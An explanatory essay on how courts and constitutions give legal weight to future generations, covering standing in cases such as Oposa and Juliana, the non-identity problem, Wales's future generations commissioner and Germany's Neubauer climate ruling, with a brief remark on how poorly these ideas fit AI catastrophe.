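# How Courts Weigh the Interests of Future Generations, and What Follows for Decisions About AI Risk

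## What does it mean to give future people legal weight?

Living people make the law, mostly for one another. They elect legislatures, bring lawsuits and consent to contracts. People who do not exist yet can do none of these things, even though some decisions fall most heavily on them, such as where to bury radioactive waste, how much carbon dioxide to emit, how much public debt to issue, and how fast to spread a technology that no one can recall. Since the 1970s, treaty negotiators, constitution-makers and judges have tried to give future people some legal weight. Lawyers call the guiding idea intergenerational equity, the principle that generations should share benefits and burdens fairly.

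Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, a ruling on the national climate law usually called *Neubauer*, that election cycles pull politics towards the short term and that future generations "naturally have no voice of their own" in it. These shortcomings of ordinary politics give judges a reason to pay attention to future generations, but they don't settle whom judges should protect or with what legal tools.

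### Whose interests?

Suppose a government licenses an underground waste store that will begin to leak in sixty years and leak for a thousand years. A girl who is ten today may drink the water at seventy, and courts already know how to protect the future interests of living people like her. Others will drink the water in 2400, but nobody can say who they will be or how many. The state may also have a duty, owed to no one in particular, to keep groundwater clean. In that case the licence would break the law even if no identifiable person could complain.

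Rulings often don't separate harm to children now, harm to the same children once they grow up, and harm to people not yet living. *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* (Nolan, 2024), a study of climate and environmental cases, found that judges sometimes considered these harms separately and sometimes all at once. Few constitutions define "future generations". In a 2018 case about deforestation in the Amazon, the young claimants argued at length that they were a future generation, and Colombia's Supreme Court agreed without giving reasons. Ontario's Superior Court of Justice was more careful. It treated future generations as people "who do not yet exist" and asked separately whether young claimants could speak for them.

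*Neubauer* distinguishes the rights of living people from the state's duty to unborn people more clearly than most rulings do. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the complainants were invoking their own rights and that unborn people hold no fundamental rights at present. But it said the state has an "objective" duty to protect them, which binds the state without giving any individual a claim.

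Future generations are people not yet born, as distinct from young people alive today. A post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, points out that a focus on the later lives of people already born fits constitutions built around the individual person, and so avoids some familiar objections to rights for the unborn. But such a claim ends when its holders die, so it covers roughly the next century. That includes much of climate policy but very little of the waste store's thousand years. The interests of the two groups can also conflict. A slow phase-out of coal may spare some of today's children a period of family unemployment but leave people born in 2080 with more climate damage. Nolan warns that a court that treats the groups as one will struggle even to state such a conflict, let alone resolve it.

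### From Stockholm to the constitutions

References to later generations are older than any legal principle about them. *'For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow'* (Bertram, 2022), a history of intergenerational equity, finds them in the United Nations Charter of 1945, which aimed to save "succeeding generations" from war, and in the whaling convention of 1946. Lawyers of the time took both as rhetoric. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, adopted at the first large UN conference on the environment, went further and proclaimed a "solemn responsibility" to protect the environment for present and future generations, but it did not explain how to weigh the two against each other. Earlier drafts had named only future generations. In 1987 a UN commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland gave the now standard definition of sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of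 later generations to meet theirs.

The American international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss turned these phrases into something closer to a doctrine. Her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations* built on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that justice does not permit favouring one generation over another merely because it comes earlier. She proposed three principles:

- **Options.** Each generation should conserve a diverse enough stock of resources for its successors to pursue their own values.
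- **Quality.** It should pass on an environment no worse, on balance, than the one it received.
- **Access.** Members of every generation should have fair access to what they inherit.

The principle of options answers the common objection that nobody can know what people in two hundred years will want, because it does not require that knowledge. A generation can keep an aquifer clean without guessing whether its successors will use the water for rice, for industry or not at all. The principle of quality is looser than it sounds, because "on balance" allows a gain in one place to offset a loss in another, and someone has to decide what the gain is worth.

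Sceptics doubted that any of this was law. Bertram quotes the international lawyer Vaughan Lowe, who in 1999 called the principle "a chimera" and found it hard to see what legal content it could have. That complaint was fair while the principle appeared mainly in preambles and declarations, but it is weaker where a constitution names a duty and a court is prepared to review compliance with it.

Constitutional clauses on future generations have spread quickly. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araujo and Koessler (2021) reviewed all written national constitutions, historical and current, and found that 81 of 196 (41 per cent) mentioned future generations as of 2021, up from only a handful a few decades earlier. Their shorter article for the legal forum Verfassungsblog (2022) dates the rise to the early 1990s, when African states and formerly communist countries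 were writing new constitutions. It also reports that older constitutions mentioned posterity in the preamble beside liberty and justice, while newer ones refer to needs, protection and responsibility, and mostly treat these as a duty of the state. Within the European Union, the Jesuit European Social Centre in Brussels (JESC, 2025) counts 15 of 27 member states with a constitutional commitment to future generations.

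Araujo and Koessler's count of constitutional clauses on future generations is better evidence of drafting habits than of protection. Foreign donors pushed for some of the clauses. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, urged Niger to create a constitutional fund for future generations. Araujo and Koessler themselves conclude that the practical effects often fall short of the text, and Nolan adds that their count does not show whether a given clause covers children already born.

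Putting such clauses in a constitution also raises a democratic objection. Thomas Jefferson asked in 1789 whether one generation has the right to bind another, and a clause that protects the people of 2060 also limits what their parliament can do. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, reply that failing to act on climate change may bind later generations even more severely. The reply is good where the damage is irreversible, since a later parliament can amend a constitution, though with difficulty, but cannot restore a melted ice sheet. It is weaker for clauses that limit public debt, since a later generation might reasonably have preferred to inherit the debt along with the railway it paid for.

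### Four legal forms

A **right** is the strongest form of legal weight, because its holder can go to court, make the state justify itself and ask for a remedy. Bolivia's 2009 constitution includes a right to a healthy environment that individuals and groups "of present and future generations" must be able to exercise. Yet as of 2022, Araujo and Koessler knew of no case in which a court had enforced an explicit right of future generations. A Brazilian case had come close. A Federal Supreme Court judge repeatedly acknowledged such rights while giving the government 60 days to produce a plan against deforestation, but the case halted when another judge asked for more information.

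Some lawyers think rights are the wrong legal form for protecting future generations. Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, argues that a constitutional right needs an identifiable holder and a definite scope, and that future generations supply neither, since people leave the group whenever they are born. Peter Lawrence, a defender of such rights whom Nolan cites, has answered that the membership of "children" also changes constantly, and the law handles children's rights well. He is right about membership, but a court can in principle list every child alive on the day it rules and hear evidence about what those children need. It can do neither for the people of 2150. Pinto e Netto proposes protecting future people through duties of the state, without claiming that they already hold rights.

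A **state duty** works in that way. Article 20a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, tells the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility toward future generations". German judges hold that the article binds parliament and that courts can review whether parliament has complied. They also hold that no one can bring a constitutional complaint based on Article 20a alone, so they considered the duty only because living people complained about their own freedoms. This difficulty in getting to court is a weakness of duties to the unborn. Ordinary statutes can create such duties too. A Welsh act obliges named public bodies to pursue national wellbeing goals, and FDSD's *Constitutions, rights and law* notes that the act also sets up a Future Generations Commissioner to advocate for later generations and advise those bodies.

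The form a clause takes depends on more than its wording. Malawi's constitution promises "full recognition to the rights of future generations", but the phrase appears in a list of principles of national policy. Averchenkova and colleagues explain that clauses of this kind may influence interpretation without being enough to compel a government to act.

A **principle of interpretation** shapes how a judge reads another rule but cannot decide a case by itself. If a statute requires "adequate" flood defences, a judge guided by intergenerational equity will ask whether they are adequate for 2090 as well as for next winter. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave the principle this role in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025. The summary *ICJ Advisory Opinion* lists intergenerational equity among the guiding principles of the applicable law, and *Obligations of States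 in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), by the environmental law network ELAW, describes such principles as guides to interpretation.

The weakest form of legal weight is a **factor that an agency must consider**. In *Gray v Minister for Planning* (2006), the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, Australia, faulted the approval process for a coal mine because the environmental assessment had left out the emissions from burning the coal, and so had failed to take intergenerational equity into account. In *Haughton v Minister for Planning* (2011), the same court upheld the approval of a power station, partly because the minister had considered, if only in general terms, what climate change would mean for later generations. An official who has considered future generations and recorded it can usually go ahead. The requirement still has some value because it puts long-term harms on the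 record, where opponents can use them.

### Proportionality, the duty to protect, and leeway

Three further ideas recur in the rulings. The first is proportionality, a test for any restriction of rights. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary, and not impose a greater burden than the aim justifies. For example, a town that wants quiet around its hospital might close the whole district to traffic, day and night. The aim is legitimate and the closure would work. But if a night-time ban on lorries would bring the same quiet, the closure is unnecessary, and if it ruins every shop in the district for a small reduction in noise, the burden is too great. Judges normally compare burdens and benefits that fall at roughly the same time. *Neubauer* was new in applying the test across decades, to the way a law spreads restrictions between earlier and later years.

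The duty to protect applies even when the state itself has harmed no one. If a private tannery dumps chromium upstream of a village, the state must set limits, inspect the tannery and enforce the rules. It must also protect people from natural dangers, such as avalanches above a settlement. The German judges add that the duty applies before any harm occurs, and all the more where a process is irreversible, which is why it can cover people not yet born.

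Leeway is the room for judgment that a court leaves to a legislature or government; European human rights law calls it the margin of appreciation. If a river floods a valley every few years, parliament might raise the dykes, move the houses or restore wetlands upstream, and judges are not especially qualified to choose among these. Under the German test, a court finds a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has taken no precautions at all, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal. Scientific uncertainty increases the leeway. Because the climate science came with ranges and confidence levels, the German court let parliament aim for warming "well below 2°C and preferably" 1.5°C, although the complainants wanted 1.5°C as a firm ceiling.

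The choice of doctrine matters a great deal. The *Neubauer* complainants lost on the duty to protect, where the legislature has wide leeway, but won on the claim that the law spread restrictions unfairly over time.

### The rival method

Another approach, used in economics and moral philosophy, leaves out most of this sorting. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome of a decision by its probability and adds up the results for everyone who may ever live. Suppose ten trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A measure that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million then counts as saving ten million lives, so it ranks above a measure that would certainly save one million people now. Aggregative longtermism is the view that such sums largely determine what we ought to do.

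Both ways of thinking are hard to apply to an AI catastrophe, meaning a disaster caused by AI systems or their misuse that kills a large part of humanity, ends it, or permanently removes its control over its future. The legal ideas developed around pollution, resources and debt, where a later generation exists to carry the burden. Bertram expects that intergenerational equity will have to extend beyond its environmental origins as lawyers turn to other long-term risks. But if everyone dies, no later generation is left with an unfair share, so a principle about sharing burdens gives little guidance beyond what the deaths of living people already supply. The sum gives extinction more weight than any other outcome, but it could also require living people to give up almost anything, including medicines that AI might have found for them, for a change in probability too small to measure.

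## Who can go to court for people not yet born?

Courts rarely open a case on their own initiative, so someone has to bring a claim, and the rules of standing determine who may. In United States federal courts, a claimant must show that she has suffered or is about to suffer an injury herself, that the injury is linked to what the defendant did, and that an order within the court's power would probably remedy it (redressability). Courts elsewhere word the test differently, but most look for a claimant who is personally affected. The test limits judges to disputes between parties with something at stake and leaves general complaints about policy to voters.

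A woman who will live beside a leaking waste store in 2400 cannot show standing, the right to bring a case, in a court today. She has no injury yet, no name and no lawyer. If a living person offers to speak for her, the judge cannot ask whether she agrees. Causation is also harder to prove the further in the future the injury is, and a later government may undo whatever the court orders today.

Even living claimants struggle when an injury is widely shared. *Litigating for the Future* (Koistinen, 2025) covers 83 climate cases, from 24 countries and three international bodies, in which a claimant or judge mentioned future generations. Several failed for lack of standing. Alaska's Supreme Court called it "perverse public policy" to turn injured people away because others had suffered the same injury, but it still dismissed a suit by young claimants because it thought the legislature and the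 executive should set climate policy first.

### Children as representatives

The best-known exception is the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Oposa vs. Factoran* (1993), often cited as *Minors Oposa*. In 1990 a group of children, with their parents and an environmental organisation, sued Fulgencio Factoran, the secretary for the environment and natural resources, to have every timber licence in the country cancelled and no new ones issued. They alleged that rainforest had covered some 16 million hectares twenty-five years earlier, and that only about 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest remained. They also alleged that loggers were clearing roughly 200,000 hectares a year and that the government had licensed logging on 3.89 million hectares. The children said they represented their own generation and "generations yet unborn".

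The trial judge dismissed the suit in 1991. He found no specific legal right in the complaint, thought logging policy was a matter for the political branches, and held that cancelling the licences would impair contracts. The Supreme Court reversed him on every point. It had "no difficulty" in ruling that the children could sue for themselves, their generation and later generations. The 1987 constitution requires the state to protect the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology", and the judges read that right as including the management of forests so that later generations can also use them. They reasoned that each generation therefore owes the next a duty to preserve nature, and that children perform this duty when they assert their own right to a sound environment.

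On this reasoning, the claimants rely on a right of their own, and the unborn enter the case as people to whom they owe something. The government had not contested the children's capacity to sue as a class, so the court heard no argument against it. The court was also deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it took the complaint's facts as true. It revived the suit but cancelled no licences, and told the children to add the licence holders as defendants if they wanted the licences cancelled. Justice Feliciano agreed with the outcome but thought the right to a healthful ecology was far too broad to decide a lawsuit, and wanted the children to identify a more specific legal duty.

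The ruling became famous abroad, but Dante Gatmaytan, a law professor at the University of the Philippines, has argued for two decades that it did not deserve the fame. In *The end of cute* (2015) he repeats his main objection, that the court would have decided the case the same way if the children had invoked only their own rights. He thinks later events proved him right. In 2010 the Supreme Court issued procedural rules that let any Filipino citizen sue under environmental laws on behalf of others, "including minors or generations yet unborn". Since any citizen can now sue, adding the unborn to the claim gains nothing. In 2015 the court heard a challenge to oil exploration in the Tañon Strait, brought in the name of its whales and dolphins. It found no need to decide whether animals could sue, because the people suing alongside them already could.

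His second complaint is about the same court's later rulings. *Artificial Judicial Environmental Activism*, which he published in 2007 under the surname Gatmaytan-Magno, examines three on environmental impact assessment. In one, the judges confined the assessment law to a short list of projects drawn up in 1981. In another, they excused a power company that had not filed required documents. In the third, they relied on a missed deadline to avoid reviewing a nickel plant. He accepts that other rulings helped the environment but calls *Oposa* an aberration.

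Factoran, who had lost the case, doubted that courts were the right place for such fights. Factoran (1994) recalled a judge whose repeated restraining orders had let an illegal logger remove the rest of his timber. Factoran was angry enough to file a disciplinary complaint.

*Oposa* did have lasting effects. Lawyers had once read the ecology clause as a mere statement of policy, but claimants can now enforce it directly (Butac, Estrada and colleagues, 2025). The 2010 rules also created new remedies, including the continuing mandamus, which lets a court order an agency to act and then supervise its compliance. But these gains come from the court's holding that the ecology clause is enforceable. Living Filipinos could have won that holding without invoking future generations, so Gatmaytan seems to be right about standing.

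He allows one exception, for cases where invoking the unborn would change the remedy. Suppose a logging company offers generous compensation to the villagers below a forest. A judge who counts only the villagers might accept it as a full remedy, but one who also counts people born in 2100 could not if the logging would wipe out species found nowhere else. The judges in *Oposa* never got as far as choosing a remedy.

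Representation also has a cost for those represented. In the Tañon Strait case, Leonen (2015), in *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait v. Angelo Reyes*, a separate opinion by one of the justices, warned that a judgment won in the name of later generations can stop them from making their own assessment when their time comes. He would allow such suits only on four conditions:

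- a clear legal basis for representing others;
- a concern that rests on an existing legal right;
- no possibility of conflicting interests among the people represented, including those still to be born;
- a threat of catastrophe so imminent that immediate protection is necessary.

Leonen thought it would be better still for the court to abandon the precedent. The third condition would rule out nearly every suit, since some people in 2100 may well prefer the road and the farmland to the forest. His worry is fair when a judgment fixes how later people must live, but it has less force when the judgment preserves a forest, because they can still decide to cut it down.

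### *Juliana*: real injuries, no remedy

In 2015, twenty-one young Americans sued their federal government over climate change. Midpage's case summary, *Kelsey Rose Juliana v. United States*, lists an environmental organisation and a representative of future generations as plaintiffs alongside them, but the decisive arguments concerned the young people themselves. They argued that officials had violated a constitutional right to a climate system that can sustain human life by promoting fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger. They asked the court to order the government to make and carry out a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air.

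On 17 January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one against the young plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* (2020). The majority did not dispute the science and called the plaintiffs' evidence "compelling". According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020), a law firm's digest, the majority found enough evidence that climate change had already harmed some of the plaintiffs, who had had to leave their homes, and that federal policy had been a substantial factor. The young people had therefore met two parts of the test, injury and causation, that a person born in 2400 could not meet.

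They lost on redressability, which requires a remedy that is likely to work and within a court's power to grant. The majority doubted that an order would work, since one country's emissions are only part of the problem, but it based its decision on the limits of judicial power. A plan to remake the energy system involves choices about cost, security and employment that the Constitution gives to Congress and the president, and judges would have had to supervise the plan for decades. Judge Hurwitz wrote that the court "reluctantly" concluded that such relief was "beyond our constitutional power".

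Judge Josephine Staton dissented. According to Courthouse News, she saw the suit as enforcing the basic principle that the Constitution "does not condone the nation's willful destruction". Sierra Club's *Will Climate Justice Be Served?* adds her argument that the "perpetuity of the Republic" is the guardian of all other rights. She compared the plaintiffs' present injuries to the first small wave of a tsunami already in sight. Her reasoning does not depend on fair shares between generations, so it would also cover a disaster that left no later generations. However, it is the opinion of one judge, and the full appeals court declined to rehear the case in 2021.

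The young people then narrowed their request and asked mainly for a declaration that the government was violating their rights. The trial judge let the narrower case proceed, but in May 2024 the appeals court ordered her to dismiss it. The federal government told the Supreme Court that it was "far too speculative and open-ended" to assume that a declaration would lead the political branches to adopt a plan, according to E&E News' *Last gasp for kids climate case*. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 24 March 2025, so it never went to trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers say *Juliana* inspired more than 60 youth-led climate suits around the world, E&E News reports. Those in the United States face the same test of standing, including *G.B. v. EPA*, which challenges how officials discount the future.

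Letting a guardian sue for the unborn would not have changed the outcome of *Juliana*, because the guardian would have needed the same order, and that order would have faced the same objection.

### Worse off than whom?

If a court did admit a guardian for the people of 2150, the guardian would have to prove that the defendant had harmed them. Harming someone normally means leaving that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this is hard to prove, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem.

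Suppose a government in 2030 chooses a cheap coal programme over an expensive switch to wind and rail. Jobs move to different towns, people meet different partners, and couples who would have met anyway have their children a few months earlier or later. A child conceived a few months later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different child. After a century or so, almost nobody alive would have existed under the other programme. A woman born in 2150 on a delta that floods every year has a hard life, but she is glad to have it. If the government had chosen wind and rail, she would never have existed and somebody else would be living there. The coal programme has therefore not made her or her neighbours worse off, and none of them can complain of it on their own account, although it has plainly left a worse world.

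Koistinen notes the objection that this reasoning overstates the role of climate policy, since countless other events also determine who is born. That is true, but it does little to weaken the argument, which requires only that the policy be one of the causes. A more effective answer relies on people's rights instead of comparing their lives with never having existed. If people have a right to safe drinking water, a company that poisons an aquifer violates the right of anyone who drinks from it, even a person who exists only because the company's factory brought her grandparents together. Parfit thought that an outcome can be worse even though it is worse for nobody in particular, so a government can act wrongly without wronging anyone.

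Judges have faced the comparison with non-existence directly in wrongful-life suits. Typically, a doctor or laboratory fails to detect a pregnant woman's rubella, she gives birth to a severely disabled child, and the child sues. The virus caused the disability, but the negligence deprived the mother of the chance to end the pregnancy, so without it the child would not have been born. In *Gleitman v. Cosgrove* (1967), the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused the claim because it could not measure life with an impairment against "the utter void of nonexistence". England's Court of Appeal took much the same view in *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), as did Australia's High Court in *Harriton v Stephens* (2006).

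A few courts avoided comparing life with a disability to non-existence. California's Supreme Court, in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), refused a deaf child damages for having been born but allowed her the extra cost of living with deafness, which a court can calculate without that comparison. France's highest civil court accepted a disabled child's claim in 2000, but parliament overturned the rule two years later. Most courts rely on the parents' claims instead. The mother existed before the negligence, lost a choice because of it, and will bear the costs, so her claim does not raise the same problem.

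Courts in climate cases have done something similar on a larger scale. The complainants whose own freedoms were at stake in *Neubauer* were already alive, so no later climate policy could change who they were. For the unborn, the German judges relied on the state's objective duty, which the state can breach without making any particular person worse off.

Ordinary negligence law also allows claims for harm done before conception more readily than wrongful-life cases suggest. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), a hospital had given a thirteen-year-old girl a transfusion of incompatible blood. About eight years later she became pregnant, and the antibodies her body had formed injured the baby. The Supreme Court of Illinois let the child sue, even though the mistake happened before the child was conceived. The judges compared her with the same child born healthy and did not ask whether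 a different transfusion would have led to a different child. Courts still limit such claims. In *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991), New York's highest court rejected a claim by the granddaughter of a woman who had taken the drug DES in pregnancy, largely because it feared unlimited liability.

### Can someone who does not exist hold a right?

There is a serious case against giving rights to people not yet born. The holder of a right can normally enforce it, waive it, or settle for something else. People not yet born can do none of this, and anyone who appoints himself to speak for them acts without their authority. A right also needs an identifiable holder, which is why Pinto e Netto prefers duties of the state. Leonen points out that Philippine law starts legal personality at birth, with an exception only for a child already conceived who is later born. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a Swiss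 climate case, the European Court of Human Rights let an association sue on behalf of living people, but it also held that only people now alive have rights under the European Convention.

The argument about control would also apply to newborn babies, who cannot enforce or waive rights, yet the law lets guardians act for them. The objection that nobody yet holds the right is harder to answer, but it depends on confusing the time when someone acts with the time when someone has the right. A builder saves money by using weak concrete in a school, and fifteen years later the ceiling falls on a nine-year-old pupil. He owed her a duty even though she did not exist when he poured the concrete, and a court reasoned the same way in *Renslow*. People alive in 2150 will have rights then, and things done now can violate those rights.

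This reply is convincing, but it establishes less than campaigners want. The injured pupil can sue when the ceiling falls. The people of 2150 will also be able to sue, but by then the company may no longer exist and the damage may be beyond repair. They need someone who can go to court for them now, which rights that begin in 2150 do not provide.

Some courts have gone further. In 2023, Panama's Supreme Court struck down a law approving a mining concession. According to Koistinen, the court considered that the rights of future generations to life, health and a sound environment outweighed any economic right, including those of investors. The ruling came after the survey that had found no court enforcing an explicit right of future generations. More often, judges do not address the issue. Claimants invoked rights of future generations in 30 of Koistinen's 83 cases, and courts used such language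 in 21. In 18 cases, claimants raised future generations but the court did not mention them, and in 14 more the court only summarised the claimants' argument.

### A commissioner in place of a claimant

Wales tried to supply an enforcer through the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which created a commissioner to act as a guardian of later generations' ability to meet their own needs. Public bodies, from ministers to local councils and health boards, must set objectives towards the act's seven national goals and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The commissioner can examine how a body takes account of the long term and make recommendations. No one has to prove an injury first, so the non-identity problem does not arise. The body must follow the recommendations unless it has good reason not to or decides on another way of meeting its objectives, and it must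 publish its response either way.

The commissioner cannot quash a decision or fine anyone. Her influence depends on argument and publicity, which makes it hard to measure. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a planned motorway around Newport, and in 2019 the first minister cancelled it, citing its cost and environmental damage. Her objections may have helped, but a government short of money might have cancelled the road anyway.

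The Act offers individuals much less. When opponents of a school closure in Neath Port Talbot tried to rely on it, a High Court judge refused to let the argument proceed, so even living pupils directly affected by the closure could not use the Act in court. She read the duty as deliberately general and aspirational, and owed to a class of people rather than to individuals. She also did not think judicial review was the way to enforce it.

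## How did Germany's Constitutional Court share a burden between generations?

The complainants in *Neubauer* faced much the same obstacle as the opponents of the Welsh school closure, since individuals cannot bring a claim based only on Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law. They still won part of their case on 24 March 2021, because the judges linked the state's duty under that article to the complainants' own freedoms.

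They were challenging the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019. The Act required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from the 1990 level by 2030, and set yearly emission limits until then for energy, industry, buildings, transport, agriculture and waste. It also adopted the goal of climate neutrality by 2050, when Germany would add no more greenhouse gas to the air than it took out. It settled almost nothing about the two decades in between. The government would set the later limits by ordinance in 2025, with the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber. If the Bundestag did not act within six sitting weeks, the Act treated it as having consented.

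### From a temperature to a number of tonnes

Parliament had taken its goal of well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C from the 2015 Paris Agreement. The judges first had to convert this temperature goal into an amount of CO2 so they could compare it with a list of yearly emissions. Warming rises roughly in line with the total CO2 emitted, so each temperature limit corresponds to a carbon budget, the total CO2 that the world can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below the limit. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, put the global budget from 2018 at 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for a 67 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C, and at 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of staying below 2°C.

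The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body, had calculated a national share. It aimed for 1.75°C with a 67 per cent chance of success and gave Germany a share equal to its share of world population, 1.1 per cent. That came to 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards. The Federal Constitutional Court compared this figure with the amounts in the Act:

| Step | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| Germany's remaining CO2 budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
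| All greenhouse gases allowed up to 2030, converted to CO2 | about 7 |
| CO2 alone, about 88 per cent of that | a little over 6 |
| CO2 left after 2030 | less than 1 |

The Act allowed 543 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, including close to half a gigatonne of CO2. At that rate, the CO2 budget left after 2030 would barely last another year. The calculation also left out CO2 from land use and from Germany's share of international flights and shipping. Yet emissions in 2030 would still be at 45 per cent of the 1990 level, far too high for the country to become neutral within months.

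The size of the budget depends heavily on the chosen temperature limit. Some complainants worked from 1.5°C and claimed that Germany's budget was about 3.5 gigatonnes, roughly half the council's figure. On that basis, Germany would have used it up by 2025.

### Emissions now, restrictions later

The judges then asked what an almost empty budget would mean for people living in Germany after 2030. Nearly everything people do, such as driving to work, heating a flat or buying a washing machine, releases CO2 directly or indirectly. The Basic Law protects these activities through specific rights or a general freedom of action. It also obliges the state to stop global warming from continuing indefinitely. When these freedoms conflict with that duty, climate protection gains weight as the planet warms. A ban on petrol cars that would have restricted freedom too much in 2021 might therefore be lawful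 in 2035.

Each tonne of CO2 that parliament allows today makes later restrictions more likely and more severe. Nobody yet knows how to remove CO2 from the air on a large scale, so a later parliament cannot undo the effect. The judges called this an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom. Although parliament had not yet restricted anyone, it had already helped determine how harsh the restrictions would be, and it had to justify that now. Anyone who waited until 2031 to complain might have found the carbon budget already used up.

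The Court treated fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", which protect a person's freedom in later decades as well as today. This let the judges apply proportionality across time. One generation may not use up large parts of the carbon budget while making a minor share of the emissions cuts if that would leave later generations with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. The complainants called that outcome an "emergency stop".

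How much freedom people lose depends on how much time they have to prepare. A ban on all transport that emits CO2 would restrict people little if Germany already had clean trains, cars and factories, but it would cut many commuters off from their jobs if most still depended on petrol. So the judges treated time to prepare as something that an early start saves for later people and a wasteful decade takes from them.

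The argument about freedom depends on the climate duty. If parliament abandoned its temperature goal, it would spare its successors every restriction, and nobody could object on grounds of freedom alone. The judges ruled out that option by treating the Paris goal as parliament's own definition of what Article 20a requires. Parliament may redefine the goal, but only openly, and it must justify any weaker goal unless new research shows that warming does less damage than scientists now fear.

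Some German commentators have asked whether this is circular, since the judges tested the Act's emission amounts against a goal in the same Act. The Bremen law professor Winter (2021) replies in *The Intergenerational Effect of Fundamental Rights* that the goal has quasi-constitutional status because parliament adopted it to carry out a constitutional mandate. That answers the charge of circularity, but the doctrine also assumes that later governments will enforce the limit. If they exceed it instead, people in 2040 will keep their petrol cars and suffer more heatwaves, which is a different harm from the loss of freedom that the judges set out to prevent.

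### A missing timetable

The judges faulted parliament only for allowing enough emissions up to 2030 to create a serious risk of harsh cuts afterwards, without making adequate rules to soften them. Parliament had to set targets beyond 2030 early and in enough detail for people to plan. The judges gave transport as an example. If parliament announces well ahead that the sector will be allowed only small amounts of emissions after a certain year, manufacturers have a reason to develop alternatives, and workers can take the change into account when they choose a job or a place to live.

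The court also required parliament to fix the size of the yearly amounts itself or set criteria for the government to follow. Parliament could not leave the matter to an ordinance that the Bundestag might approve by doing nothing. The unanimous court gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to comply and left the amounts up to 2030 in force.

The other claims failed, including the one based on the duty to protect life and health. The judges accepted that the path to 2030 might still suit a 2°C limit, because the government had first named the 55 per cent figure in 2010, when it was presumably aiming at 2°C. But they thought Germany could protect people's health by adapting, for example with fresh-air corridors in cities and better flood defences. The Berlin lawyer Buser (2022), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, objects that they cited no scientific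 evidence for this. The judges relied largely on the government's own adaptation reports, so the objection has some force.

The judges also found no breach of Article 20a. The Act would largely use up the 6.7-gigatonne budget by 2030 but would not exceed it, and the figure was too uncertain to serve as an exact limit. Two studies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51 or 52.2 per cent, short of the 2030 target, but the judges held that the government still had time to close the gap.

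The court shared out the burden of cutting emissions, not the damage from climate change. That difference mattered for the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, who face some of the worst floods and heat. The argument about freedom could not help them because Germany will never restrict their driving or heating. The judges left open whether Germany has a duty to protect them, but held that it would have met any such duty by joining the Paris Agreement and passing laws to carry it out. Winter thinks the judges should have given more weight to the extreme conditions in poorer countries.

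The German complainants had asked for protection of their health, work and property, but the judges, Winter observes, turned this into a claim to a fair share of the freedom to use energy. He adds that the complainants had little reason to mind, since both claims led towards stricter emissions cuts. For people born later, however, the two claims differ greatly. Restrictions on energy use should ease once Germany has replaced fossil fuels, perhaps by the middle of the century, when a complainant who was ten in 2021 will be about forty. Seas may go on rising for hundreds or thousands of years, and the people who will live beside them can rely only on the state's objective duty under Article 20a.

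The judges held that this duty requires the state to leave nature in a condition that lets later generations go on preserving it without "radical abstinence".

### What the judges did with uncertainty

The size of the budget was very uncertain. The IPCC estimated that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could change it by 400 gigatonnes in either direction, almost as much as the whole 1.5°C budget. Uncertainty about past warming could change it by 250 gigatonnes either way, and so could changes in other greenhouse gases. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands could reduce it by up to 100 more. Dividing the budget among countries also involves a judgment about fairness, because population is only one possible basis. The federal government accepted the IPCC's estimates as reliable but argued that they were too uncertain to support any conclusions.

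The judges answered that the true budget could just as well be smaller than the council's figure. They held that Article 20a places a special duty of care on parliament when the science of an environmental harm is uncertain, especially if a decision has irreversible effects. Parliament must consider even mere indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible, as long as these are "sufficiently reliable". The IPCC's estimates met that standard because the panel reviews the research through a controlled process and states openly what remains in doubt.

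The rule requires parliament to take credible warnings into account but leaves it considerable leeway in deciding how to respond. The judges also required parliament to keep adapting the law as knowledge improves, so a goal that was acceptable in 2021 may not remain so. They cited the court's 1978 ruling on the Kalkar nuclear reactor to support the idea that a law which accepts a serious risk to rights may have to keep that risk to a minimum.

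Winter sees an inconsistency in how the judges used the budget. They called it too uncertain to decide whether parliament had breached its duties to protect health and the climate, but treated it as a firm basis for demanding a fairer distribution between generations.

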